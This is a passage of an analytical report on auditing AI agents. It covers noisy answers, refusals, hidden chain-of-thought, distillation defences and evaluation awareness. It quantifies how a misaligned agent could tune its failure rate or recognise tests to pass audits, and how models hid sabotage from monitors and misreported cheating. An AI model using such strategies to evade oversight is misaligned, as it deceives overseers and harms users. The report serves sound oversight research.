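In practice, someone with a resettable copy of an agent sees a sample of its actions. They can estimate the policy from that sample, but they don't learn the full policy or the agent's next action. If the agent cheats one time in six, as Bob's 83% agent does, they have about a 95% chance of seeing it cheat at least once in 17 runs.

An auditor could end up in Alice's position. If the owner knows how much cheating an auditor will tolerate, the agent can cheat exactly that much. Alice has this problem because she decides what to tolerate after seeing the policy. An overseer that binds itself to a stricter rule in advance avoids it.

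*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) models this kind of rule. A tester runs the agent in simulation one or more times and deploys it only if it behaves well every time. The agent can't remember earlier runs or tell a test from deployment. In one example, a misaligned agent gets a payoff of 10 for the bad action it prefers and 1 for the good one, but by default it gets nothing if it misbehaves in a test.

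Suppose an agent faces n tests and then one deployment, and misbehaves with probability b each time. Its expected payoff is (1 − b)ⁿ(1 + 9b). By this report's calculation, the agent's best b is about 44% with one test, 26% with two and 7% with five. With nine or more tests, it does best never to misbehave. The tests therefore change the agent's behaviour as well as measuring it, which the paper describes as a disciplining effect.

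The effect is weaker when a deployed agent has many chances to misbehave. In the earlier coding-assistant example, the company uses the assistant 10,000 times after its 1,000 tests. Kovařík and colleagues call the 1-in-20,000 calculation naive because it assumes a misaligned assistant fails at a fixed rate and doesn't adapt to the tests.

Suppose instead that the assistant can't recognise a test but can choose its failure rate, b, to get as much insecure code into use as possible. It then maximises b(1 − b)¹⁰⁰⁰, which gives b = 1/1,001. It would have about a 37% chance of passing all the tests, after which it would produce about ten insecure programs. If the company initially put the probability that the assistant was misaligned at 50%, a clean record would lower it only to about 27%. Randomness helps the assistant here because a failure that always occurred on the same kind of task would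 be easier to track down.

### What noisy answers cost each side

An owner could add noise to the agent's answers instead of randomising over whole actions. Suppose the noise reverses each yes-or-no answer with probability q. The calculations in the rest of this section are this report's own, using published search methods where named.

The simplest response for the buyer is to ask each question several times and go with the majority, a method that Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, analyzes as a benchmark for better ones. By a standard inequality due to Hoeffding, the majority of n independent answers is wrong with probability at most

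exp(−n(1 − 2q)²/2).

With q = 0.1, the bound is exp(−0.32n). Seventeen repetitions of each question reduce it to about 0.4%, so the chance of an error anywhere in the ten questions to the $700 seller is at most about 4%. That takes the buyer 170 queries instead of 10, which overstates the protection because the bound is loose. By an exact count, seven repetitions of each question, or 70 queries, keep the total chance of error under 3%.

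Better methods use the earlier answers to choose each question, rather than repeating every question the same number of times. In *Noisy searching*, Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021) give each possible limit a weight for how likely it is. After each answer, the searcher raises the weights of the limits that fit it relative to those that don't, then asks about a price that splits the total weight roughly in half. For N possible limits, this takes about log₂N/(1 − H(q)) queries plus smaller terms, where H(q) is the entropy of the noise, the number of bits of information it destroys in each answer. With 1,024 limits and q = 0.1, the main term is 10/0.53, or about 19 queries. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) gives a lower bound that includes the allowed chance of error. For a 5% chance, it comes to about 21 queries on average, though the formula becomes exact only as the number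 of prices grows very large.

The auditor must detect a much weaker signal. Suppose the agent lies about the goods in one run out of 1,000, at random, and the test records whether it lied in each run. Without noise, about 3,000 clean runs rule out a lie this frequent with 95% confidence, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If noise reverses each record with probability q = 0.1, an honest agent appears to lie in 10% of runs, and the lying agent in 0.1 + 0.001 × 0.8 = 10.08%. The standard error of the measured rate after n runs is about 0.3/√n. The auditor needs about 140,000 runs to reduce it to 0.0008, the difference between the two rates.

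| Chance that an answer is reversed | Buyer's queries, majority vote | Buyer's queries, best method (rough) | Auditor's runs for a difference of one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 120 | 12 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 170 | 21 | 140,000 |
| 25% | 430 | 61 | 750,000 |

A difference of one standard error is weak evidence. For a 95% chance of catching the fault and no more than a 5% chance of accusing an honest agent, the auditor needs a difference of about 3.3 standard errors. At q = 0.1, that takes 1.5 million runs, about 500 times as many as without noise. A skilled buyer needs only about twice as many queries as before, because it only has to tell an agent that says yes 90% of the time from one that says yes 10% of the time. The gap widens for rarer faults. For a lie in one run out of 10,000, the auditor needs 14 million noisy runs to reach one standard error, compared with 30,000 runs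 without noise to rule the lie out.

The auditor also has to know q very precisely. If the owner declares a noise rate of 10% and the true rate is 10.08%, an honest agent looks exactly like one that lies once in 1,000 runs, however many tests the auditor runs. An owner could therefore hide rare lies by slightly overstating the noise rate.

Auditors can much more easily find a fault that a particular situation reliably triggers. Suppose the agent always lies in one situation out of 1,000. The auditor can try 3,000 situations once each, then repeat each of the 300 or so that produced a bad answer 17 times. This takes about 8,100 queries and has a 93% chance of finding such a fault, with almost no false alarms. Noise of this kind is therefore most harmful to audits for random failures, such as those of the strategic coding assistant.

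### Which answers should be noisy?

Random behaviour makes the auditor's work harder because it can make an honest answer look like a lie. If the agent randomises only among harmless options, such as its wording or whether it opens at $880 or $890, the auditor can still recognise a lie about rust whenever it appears, and 3,000 runs are enough. But this kind of randomness does little to hide the $700 from the buyer, who can still tell a copy of the agent that this is the last turn and ask whether it would accept a given price.

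Noise protects the price only if it affects what the agent accepts, which is expensive for the owner. The live agent must be noisy too, or the buyer could average out the copy's noise and then deal with a predictable seller. An agent that reverses 10% of its decisions will accept a $1 offer one time in ten. A buyer who offers $1 in each of six rounds has a 47% chance of getting the goods at that price.

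A sensible owner would make the noise one-sided, so that the agent sometimes refuses a price above its limit but never accepts one below it. The owner loses some good sales this way, but the auditor's test with an invented limit of $430 works as well as before, since any sale below $430 is a real fault. The noise doesn't hinder the buyer much either, because one "yes" still proves that the limit is no higher than the price offered. If the agent refuses acceptable prices 10% of the time, it refuses the same acceptable price three times in a row only once in 1,000 tries. A buyer who asks about each price up to three times therefore needs at most 30 queries and finds the exact limit at least 99% of the time.

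A more natural kind of randomness would make the agent more likely to say yes as the price rises. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) studies how to find the point where the chance of a "yes" crosses a given level. The search takes many queries only if the chance hardly changes at that point. If the agent said yes to 45% of offers below its limit and 55% of offers above it, the main term in the paper's formula would be about 1,400 queries. At a cent per session, the buyer would spend $14 to save $99, and the owner's agent would accept almost half of the offers that lose money.

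### Noise that repeats with the question

All the methods that rely on repetition assume that the noise is fresh each time. An owner could defeat them by computing each reversal from the question and a secret key, so that the same question always gets the same answer. A buyer who asked the ten questions once each would get all ten correct answers only 35% of the time, and asking again wouldn't help. An auditor also couldn't tell by repeating a question whether a bad answer was noise or the agent's real conduct.

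The buyer can get around this by asking about $766 and $768 instead of repeating the question about $767. These questions bring fresh noise but almost always have the same true answer. An auditor often can't do the same, because rewording a question about honesty may change how the agent behaves, which makes the two answers harder to combine.

Fixed noise can even make the owner worse off if the live agent uses the same key as the copy. Suppose the copy accepts $650 because the noise reversed its answer. The live agent will also accept $650 when the buyer asks in the same way. In a reversal of the password case, the noise hides the agent's limit but reveals what the agent will do, which is worth more to the buyer.

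### A price is part of the policy

Randomness protects a password because an exploiter needs to know the particular draw. It gives less protection to a reservation price, which shapes the agent's choices on every occasion. A buyer who knows that the agent will accept anything above $700 can offer $701 without predicting any random numbers, and can repeat the offer if the agent refuses by chance. Similarly, if an agent with cyclic preferences makes each losing swap only 90% of the time, a trader needs a few more attempts but still collects the same dollar per swap.

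The policy could still discourage a low offer. If the agent accepted $701 only 10% of the time and $800 90% of the time, and the buyer had a single chance, offering $701 would gain the buyer about $20 on average and offering $800 would gain $90. A buyer who had studied the copy would then offer more than one who hadn't. But this would protect the agent only because it was willing to lose a profitable sale, and only if the buyer could find that out.

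## What do auditors lose when an agent or its provider withholds answers?

An agent that can't hide its price limit by answering at random can instead refuse to answer. Its owner might tell it never to state its limit, to decline hypothetical offers, or to respond to an offer only when a "yes" commits the buyer to pay. Each rule blocks some questions from auditors as well as buyers.

### What a refusal tells the buyer

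The rule against stating the limit is worth having because it has almost no downside and some models in Liu's tests leaked their client's limit in most episodes. But the questions in the ten-question search were only about whether the $700 seller would accept particular prices, not what its limit was.

An agent that declines hypothetical offers blocks only the questions that a buyer admits are hypothetical. A buyer with a copy of the agent can instead say "$511 is my final offer", as a real buyer might, and an agent that won't respond to that can't trade.

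The agent could refuse only the sensitive questions, but then its refusals reveal information. Suppose the seller with the $700 limit answers honestly but declines to discuss any price within $50 of that limit. It says no to $511, yes to $767 and no to $639, and declines to discuss $703. Six more questions find the lowest price it won't discuss, $650, and another six find the highest, $750. A buyer who guesses that the limit is halfway between them finds it after 16 questions instead of ten.

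A refusal hides the agent's limit only if the agent is equally likely to refuse at every possible limit. Suppose it would refuse a question 90% of the time if its limit were $700 and 30% of the time if its limit were $800. By Bayes' rule, one refusal triples the odds of $700 against $800. If both probabilities were 90%, the refusal would leave the odds unchanged. An agent that declines every question about price meets this condition, but it also turns away honest buyers who want to know whether an offer is worth making.

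Under the binding rule, the buyer deposits the money before the agent responds, and a "yes" completes the sale. The search by halving then ends at the first "yes", as in live bargaining. But a "no" still costs the buyer nothing. The buyer can start at $500 and raise its offer by $10 each time, and the 21st offer buys the goods for $700. To prevent this, the owner also has to limit the number of offers or keep part of the deposit when an offer fails. A limit does little if the buyer can open a new session.

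The binding rule doesn't protect an agent with cyclic preferences, because a trader who is mapping those preferences earns a dollar from every swap the agent accepts. It also doesn't bind anyone who runs a copy of the agent on their own computer, since they can fake the deposit. The next section discusses whether the agent could notice the fake.

### Which checks an auditor can still make

The binding rule makes some audits expensive and others almost free. To check that the agent never sells below its limit, say $430, the auditor offers less than that. A sound agent rejects every offer, so the auditor pays nothing, while a faulty one sells at a price below the limit. But testing whether the agent accepts lower prices from some groups of customers than from others takes hundreds of queries, and the auditor must buy each time the agent accepts. If the agent accepted half of 400 offers at $750,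 the auditor would have to spend $150,000.

An auditor also asks what the agent would do in situations that are hard to arrange, such as a rival seller's agent proposing a common price. If the agent declines hypothetical questions, the auditor has to stage the situation, with another agent playing the rival. This takes more work and gives the agent more chances to notice something artificial.

Auditors lose less than it seems, because models' descriptions of their own conduct are poor evidence. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked models about their cheating in its cybersecurity tests, the models described it as wrong in fewer than half of cases, The Decoder reports. AISI found that even models that acknowledged the actions often described them as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

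Refusals can also leave gaps that more testing can't fill. Suppose an auditor asks 3,000 questions about the condition of the goods, and the agent answers 2,400 truthfully and declines 600. If the refusals are unrelated to honesty, the auditor can ask 750 more questions to get about 3,000 answers in total. But if the agent declines exactly where it would lie to a paying customer, it could lie in 20% of real sales, and even 30,000 questions would leave the same 20% unanswered. Noisy answers are less damaging here because an auditor who knows the noise rate can average the noise out by asking enough questions.

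The missing answers matter only if the agent would give them to real customers. If it says nothing about rust to anyone, it isn't lying about rust, and the auditor can report that it doesn't answer.

### Why AI companies hide their models' reasoning

The best-documented case of withholding involves AI model providers trying to keep rival developers from copying their models through distillation. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of distilling the company's Claude models without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and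 over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It bases these attributions on network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is valuable to a distiller because the student model can imitate the steps as well as the result. Companies with such models typically hide the full text from users, according to *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Users may instead see a summary written by a second model, or only the answer.

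Hiding a model's reasoning hasn't stopped rivals from trying to get it. Anthropic says that DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

OpenAI hid the reasoning of its o1 models when it released them in September 2024. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning, in a passage Willison quotes in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. The monitoring rationale has some merit. OpenAI has found that models often state their intentions openly in their reasoning, even writing "Let's hack" when they plan to subvert a task. It also found that strong supervision of the reasoning can teach a model to hide its intent while it continues to misbehave. If users could read the raw reasoning, OpenAI would have to make it comply with the same content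 rules as the answers, so keeping it private makes it easier to avoid such supervision.

Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum add that a distilled model may have the teacher's dangerous capabilities without its safeguards. Anthropic and the Forum's member companies lose money to distillation, but the concern is reasonable, since a student model trained on the teacher's answers about coding learns little about which requests to refuse.

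These arguments for hiding the reasoning from the public apply much less to an auditor who would keep it confidential. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that OpenAI gave it raw reasoning from the GPT-5.6 Sol model. But most independent auditors don't get such access and see only what customers see.

### What monitors miss without the reasoning

With OpenAI's help, METR (2026) measured how much the hidden text matters. It gave AI agents a main task, such as finding out how many people voted in an Austrian election, and a secret side task, such as installing software with a known security hole. A second model, the monitor, was told only about the main task. It read a record of the agent's work and estimated the probability that the agent was doing something else. METR set the alarm threshold so that each monitor would flag 5% of innocent runs.

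| Agent | Caught without reasoning | Caught with reasoning | What the monitor could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52% | 80% | Raw reasoning |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 78% | A summary of the reasoning |

The percentages, which METR corrected in July 2026, are averages over several monitors and count only runs in which the agent completed the side task. Without GPT-5's reasoning, the monitors missed 48% of these runs instead of 20%. Claude's smaller difference may mean that summaries omit what a monitor needs, or that there was less room for improvement because the monitors already caught Claude often from its actions. The experiment had only six main tasks and nine side tasks, and METR hadn't trained or coached the agents to conceal what they were doing.

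When GPT-5 failed as a monitor, the agent had usually done most of the side task in its reasoning. For example, an agent can count the odd numbers in a short list without taking any action, so the monitor can find only a single number in a notes file. A bargaining agent could likewise decide in its reasoning to charge a customer more because of their accent. Each offer would look like ordinary haggling, and an auditor who couldn't see the reasoning would need many paired tests to find the pattern.

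AISI's results for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol support the same conclusion. AISI found monitors that saw only actions significantly less reliable than monitors that read the reasoning, according to Forkast, a trade news site. In 76% of the runs in which the model continued the sabotage, it reasoned about the sabotage without disclosing it. It also often omitted or played down cheating in its summaries for users, while calling the same conduct cheating in its reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) likewise describes monitoring the reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

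But the reasoning isn't a full confession either. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, The Decoder reports, models often didn't flag their cheating there.

### Reasoning that a second model has rewritten

A company could show users an altered version of a model's reasoning instead of hiding it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which an assistant model rewrites the original model's reasoning to make it bad training material. Another model proposes several instructions for the assistant. The researchers use each instruction to rewrite a set of reasoning traces, train small student models on them, and measure how much accuracy the students lose. The proposing model then uses these scores to suggest better instructions.

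The final answer has to stay correct, and the text has to stay coherent enough that a distiller won't notice the changes and remove them. In the paper's tests, the method cut student accuracy by up to 61.3%, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or improved.

A rewritten trace could be worse for an auditor than hidden reasoning because it looks complete, whereas an auditor who sees no reasoning knows that something is missing. Ma and colleagues require the new text to preserve the meaning of the original, so a plan to cheat might well still appear in it. But an auditor who has only the new text can't check whether the plan was left out.

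### How well do the defences stop distillation?

If these defences worked well, they might justify what auditors lose. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared ten defences and six ways of distilling a model. In the defence tests, they trained each student, a Qwen2.5-7B model, on 1,000 answers from a much larger open-weight teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

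Three of the defences alter the teacher's answers to make them less useful for training. They are antidistillation sampling, which changes how the teacher picks its words; DOGe, which retrains the teacher's final layer; and Ma and colleagues' trace rewriting. Liu and colleagues tested all three against three kinds of distiller. SeqKD trains the student directly on the teacher's answers to a fixed pool of questions. SODA uses the same pool and trains the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. QEDKS generates its own questions from templates and follows up on the answers. The table shows the change in the student's average accuracy on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, in percentage points.

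| Distiller | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| SODA | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| QEDKS | −3.5 | +0.4 | −0.8 |

The largest loss was 3.5 points, and in two cases the student scored slightly higher with the defence than without it. Trace rewriting was the most consistent of the three, but it never lowered the student's score by as much as one point. The difference from the 61.3% that Ma and colleagues report may come from the questions, since about 80% of the benchmark's shared pool were general user requests. These probably give a rewriter less reasoning to disrupt than the reasoning problems in the original tests.

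Another approach is to put a hidden statistical mark in the answers and look for it later in suspected copies. Auditors would lose little, because they could still ask anything and get a usable answer. But the three marking methods in the benchmark often left no reliable trace in the student. A further method, which compared each suspect's answers with the teacher's on 508 questions, mostly gave the distilled students lower scores than models that hadn't been distilled from the teacher. Ma and colleagues, however, report near-perfect detection with their own mark.

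### Detectors see queries, not intent

The benchmark's remaining three defences try to detect a distiller from its queries, which they examine in batches of 50. A small language model turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the detector compares the batch with batches of ordinary traffic. Liu and colleagues set the thresholds so that about 5% of ordinary batches would raise an alarm.

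| Detector | SeqKD batches flagged (of 20) | QEDKS batches flagged (of 20) | Ordinary batches flagged (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| PRADA | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| SEAT | 1 | 20 | 0 |

Two detectors caught every QEDKS batch but almost nothing from SeqKD because the questions came from different sources. SeqKD's questions resembled ordinary use, while QEDKS had expanded three starting questions into 498 variations on templates and 499 follow-ups. Liu and colleagues note that the detectors observe queries and not the attacker's intent.

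An auditor's questions tend to look more like those of QEDKS. To find out when an agent lies about rust, an auditor might write a few scenarios, vary the price and the buyer's manner in each, and follow up on suspicious answers. The benchmark didn't include audits, but these detectors seem likely to flag a careful auditor and miss a distiller who copies ordinary users' questions.

Auditors can't take much reassurance from the measured false-alarm rates. Each detector was tested on only four ordinary batches, so PRADA's rate of 25% means that it flagged one. A detector that flagged none of the four could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 53% at the usual 95% confidence level, because 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. An auditor needs 3,000 runs to rule out a lie told once in 1,000, and these fill 60 batches if each run is one query. Even at a false-alarm rate of 5%, an auditor whose questions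 look entirely ordinary would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of at least one false alarm over those batches, if false alarms are independent.

A bargaining agent would gain little from such a detector. The buyer who found the $700 asked ten questions, a fifth of a batch, so the detector might never examine that buyer.

Better figures exist for a related error, refusing harmless questions. In its system card for GPT-5.6 (a document describing the model's safety tests), OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 wrongly refused about 30% of harmless biology questions, GPT-5.5 about 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol about 1%. These refusals guard against misuse, not distillation, so the numbers don't carry over directly. But they show that the refusal rate can change greatly between versions of a model, which would make it hard for an auditor to compare the versions on the questions they answered.

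### Warnings and bans

A company that identifies a distiller can close the distiller's accounts. Anthropic looks for groups of accounts with identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. But when it bans one account, another takes its place, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The distillers' accounts averaged nearly 700 exchanges each. An auditor who sends 3,000 queries from one account in their own name therefore stands out more than the average distiller's account and has more to lose from a ban.

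Within days of o1's release, OpenAI emailed warnings to some users who had asked the model about its reasoning. It told them that it had flagged their requests for "attempting to circumvent safeguards" and that they could lose access after further violations. Landymore's *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning* retells the story, which Ars Technica broke ("Strawberry" was the model's code name). Some users said that the word "reasoning" alone had triggered a warning.

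PC Gamer's *'Please halt this activity'* reports that Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, got a warning after telling the model *not* to say anything about its "reasoning trace". The filter was presumably meant to catch the opposite request. 80 Level reports that Marco Figueroa of Mozilla also received an email, and that he complained that jailbreaking the model (prompting it to ignore its restrictions) for research had put him on a list of people to ban. These complaints came from users whose access was at risk, and they don't show how many researchers OpenAI banned, if any.

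In March 2026, OpenAI launched a reward programme that accepts reports of outputs revealing proprietary information about a model's reasoning (OpenAI, 2026). The programme helps the company close leaks, but it doesn't entitle outsiders to use the reasoning to check how the model behaves. General jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI runs private programmes for some of them.

OpenAI also acknowledges in the GPT-5.6 system card that action against accounts is "a coarse tool" that may catch valuable defensive work in biology and cybersecurity, so it offers vetted users separate access. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for security research and education because distillers had often used those routes to set up fraudulent accounts.

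## What can a test show if the agent behaves differently in an offline copy?

Suppose a seller's agent answers only after the buyer deposits money. A buyer who runs a copy of the agent on their own computer can easily fool it with a fake deposit. The owner could train the agent to stop negotiating when it detects a fake, and the ten-question search would then return nothing. If the agent never mistook a real customer for a fake one, real customers would get the same service as before and the owner would lose no sales, which makes this defence more attractive than random answers or refusals.

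Many small details can reveal to an agent that it is in a copy. For example, the bank's confirmation might have the wrong format, or the clock might not match the dates in the messages. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI says that its more capable models more easily notice inconsistent tool replies, synthetic data, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a certain behaviour. Newer models can therefore recognise an environment as artificial even if earlier models did not.

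Older software also behaves differently when it detects a test. Some computer viruses check for signs that they are on a honeypot, a decoy machine that antivirus companies set up to study them, and act harmless if they find any. Kovařík and colleagues' 2025 paper on AI testing describes the resulting arms race, in which the companies keep building more convincing decoys. It also cites Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to switch to a low-emission mode when they detected an emissions test. Volkswagen used much the same technique to deceive a regulator that virus makers use to evade their adversaries, as the seller's owner would like to do.

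### How reliable must the detection be?

If the agent recognises 90% of the sessions in which it is a copy and goes silent in those, the buyer can reset the copy and try again, so the search takes about 100 sessions instead of ten. At one cent per session, the buyer spends $1 to save $99. The search costs as much as it saves only when the agent recognises about 99.9% of these sessions, because the buyer then needs 10,000 of them. At that rate, an auditor who wants 3,000 answers needs about 3 million sessions, which cost $30,000.

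In these figures, whether the copy recognizes that it is offline is a matter of chance in each session. But a buyer who works out which clue the copy relied on can remove it and get an answer every time. The owner could make that harder by having the copy bluff, for example by acting as though its limit were $850. The buyer then wouldn't know that the search had failed, but neither would an auditor.

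The owner can also reverse the default, so that the agent negotiates only when it has proof that the sale is real, such as a confirmation digitally signed by the bank. A buyer can remove signs of a test from a copy's surroundings but can't forge the signature. The buyer could still record one genuine confirmation and replay it to the copy, which won't remember it after a reset, so this design probably also needs hardware that prevents people from re-running the agent.

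### What a clean record is worth

Consider two sellers whose owners have both trained them to go silent in copies. One is honest with real customers, and the other lies to them about rust. An auditor who runs 3,000 tests on either gets 3,000 silences. Bayes' rule shows how much the auditor should learn from this:

odds of dishonesty after the tests = odds before × P(record | dishonest) / P(record | honest).

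The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Here both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The same is true if both agents answer truthfully in copies instead of going silent. If neither agent could recognise a copy, and the dishonest one lied at random in one run out of 1,000, 3,000 runs without a lie would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.05, which would cut the odds of dishonesty by a factor of 20.

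Training agents to go silent in offline copies also removes a warning sign. Without that training, an honest agent might go silent in 1% of test sessions and a dishonest one in 20%, so each silence would multiply the odds of dishonesty by 20. With the training, both might go silent in 95% of sessions, and silence would no longer help an auditor tell an honest agent from a dishonest one.

### One set of tests, three assistants

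How strongly a clean test record suggests that an agent is safe depends on whether the agent adapts to tests and whether it can recognise them. The coding-assistant game of Kovařík and colleagues separates these two factors. It has 1,000 tests, 10,000 uses and a 50% prior probability that the assistant is misaligned. The company uses the assistant only if it passes every test, which an aligned assistant always does. The table compares three kinds of misaligned assistant, and the last column is calculated with Bayes' rule.

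| Misaligned assistant | Chance of passing all the tests | Insecure programs in use, if it passes | Chance that an assistant with a clean record is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in a fixed 1% of tasks | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004% |
| Chooses its failure rate, can't recognise tests | 37% | 10 | 27% |
| Recognises every test | 100% | Up to 10,000 | 50% |

The tests restrain the second assistant even when it passes them, but nothing restrains the third, which can write secure code in every test and behave however it chooses afterwards.

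Partial recognition falls in between. Suppose an assistant recognises 90% of tests and fails 1% of the tasks it doesn't recognise as tests. It would pass all 1,000 tests 37% of the time. If it recognises 99% of tests, it would pass them all 90% of the time, and a clean record would lower the company's suspicion only from 50% to about 48%.

The second assistant's numbers rest on a fine balance. They assume that it gains nothing and loses nothing by writing a secure program in real use. More generally, let a secure program be worth u to the assistant, where an insecure one is worth 1 and never being put to use is worth 0. Kovařík and colleagues show that its best failure rate is

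1 − (1/(1 − u)) × (1,000/1,001),

or zero if that comes out negative. With u = 0.001, the assistant values staying in use just enough that it never fails. With u = −0.001, its best failure rate is 0.2%, and it passes the tests 14% of the time. With u = −0.01, the rate is 1.1%, and it passes about once in 57,000 attempts. Ordinary testing therefore works well against most assistants of this type, as long as they can't recognise a test. For the assistant that can, u makes no difference to the result, unless it prefers writing secure code anyway.

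A test can show what an assistant is able to do even if the assistant recognises every test. If it writes secure code in 1,000 tests, the company can rule out incompetence on those tasks. Likewise, tests of the seller could show that it knows how to describe a rusty bicycle accurately, but not that it will do so outside the tests.

The auditor must also be able to recognise a fault. Kovařík and colleagues add a third option to the game, which lets the assistant do some harm without risk of detection. A misaligned assistant would then never behave well, because it could always choose this option instead. For example, a seller might call a worn chain "lightly used", which could pass for an honest opinion in both a test and a real sale.

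### Why testing depends on forgetting

The game comes from a model in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024). A company wants an agent to do a task, but the agent may prefer to do it badly. The company can't punish the agent or limit what it does. It can only test the agent beforehand in simulated versions of the task, with the option of erasing the agent's memory between runs or testing several identical copies.

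In game theory, an agent has imperfect recall if it forgets information it once had. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* describes one form, absentmindedness, in which the agent can't tell whether it has faced the same decision before. In Chen and colleagues' model, absentmindedness produces the disciplining effect described earlier. It also leads a misaligned agent to misbehave in some tests, because the agent thinks the task might be real, and the company can then catch it.

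The main case is an agent that would rather never be deployed than do the task properly. Enough tests will almost certainly catch it. For example, if doing the task badly is worth 1 to the agent and doing it well is worth −1, its best strategy against ten tests is to do the task well about 45% of the time, and it then passes all ten about once in 2,700 attempts.

The company could draw the number of tests at random to make it harder for an agent with a normal memory to tell tests from real sessions. But the agent would know that the last possible session must be real, and a misaligned agent would certainly misbehave in it. A company with serious doubts would therefore refuse to deploy the agent in that session, even if the draw required it. Chen and colleagues prove that unless the company can bind itself to follow the draw, it does no better with the tests than by acting on its initial suspicion.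 If the agent forgets, the company can catch misaligned agents without this commitment.

Resetting the copy let the buyer find the $700, and it also makes these tests effective. An agent that can tell when it is a copy doesn't have to guess whether a task is real.

### Occasional clues

An agent might only sometimes recognise whether it is being tested. Chen and colleagues analyse a case in which each task either reveals for certain whether it is real or reveals nothing. A misaligned agent then behaves well when it knows it is being tested and misbehaves when it knows the task is real. It is harder for the agent to decide what to do when it can't tell.

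Suppose the coding assistant can never recognize a test, but it can recognize a share q of real uses as real. It could wait and fail only in those uses. If it also fails in a small share b of the tasks it can't identify, it adds about (1 − q)b failures per use but lowers its chance of passing the tests by about 1,000b. Passing is worth q failures per use, so waiting is better if 1,000q is at least 1 − q, which means that the assistant can recognize at least one real use in 1,001.

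The next table shows the results of Chen and colleagues' formula for several cases, again with u = 0. The last two columns give the number of insecure programs that a misaligned assistant writes in 10,000 uses after passing the test.

| What gives itself away | Chance of passing all the tests | Insecure programs after 1,000 tests | Insecure programs after 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% | 10 | 1 |
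| 1 real use in 1,000 | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 1 real use in 100 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 9 tests in 10 | 37% | 100 | 10 |
| 99 tests in 100 | 37% | 1,000 | 100 |

If some sign reliably distinguishes real use from testing, an agent can pass every test and still misbehave whenever it sees that sign, so adding more tests doesn't help. According to Kovařík and colleagues, Hewlett-Packard's printers worked in a similar way. The printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing, then began to reject them several months after a software update. No short test would have found this.

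When the assistant can recognize tests by certain signs, it still risks being caught if it misbehaves in tasks without those signs, so extra tests help. In the last two rows, ten times as many tests cut the number of insecure programs by a factor of ten. If the assistant can recognize, for example, 9,999 in 10,000 tests, it fails every time it sees no sign of a test. A company then catches it 10% of the time with 1,000 tests and 39% of the time with 5,000.

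The owner of the $700 seller has a similar choice between two designs. An agent that goes silent when it notices signs that it is a copy resembles the assistant that recognises most tests, and an auditor can partly compensate by testing more. An agent that negotiates only on proof of a real sale resembles the assistant that recognises real use, so more tests don't help. The second design is worse for the auditor but protects the price better, because a buyer can remove signs of a copy more easily than they can forge a bank's signature.

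These results depend on how much a misaligned agent dislikes behaving well. If it loses as much by behaving well as it gains by misbehaving, waiting is worthwhile only when it can recognize about half of real uses as real. Chen and colleagues also prove that enough tests will almost certainly catch an agent with such a dislike if every clue that occurs in real use also occurs in tests with at least some minimum probability. An auditor of the $700 seller would therefore need genuine bank confirmations for some of the tests, and the agent must not be able to tell that they belong to a test.

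### Won't models recognise tests anyway?

An owner might reply that training models to spot copies changes little, because models are learning to recognise tests on their own. Training can make a model's behaviour depend on whether it is being tested, even when nobody intends this. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to weed out fast-replicating digital organisms by measuring replication during certain episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly the rest of the time.

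Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, seems to be growing in this way. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), from the research programme LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, measured it in 12 models using 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether the requester already seemed to know what a good response would look like. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model to bring out its best performance.

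They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect recognition gives 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Of the closed models tested, the newest from each company scored highest for that company: 0.89 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 0.83 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.87 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three companies have since released newer models. The four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

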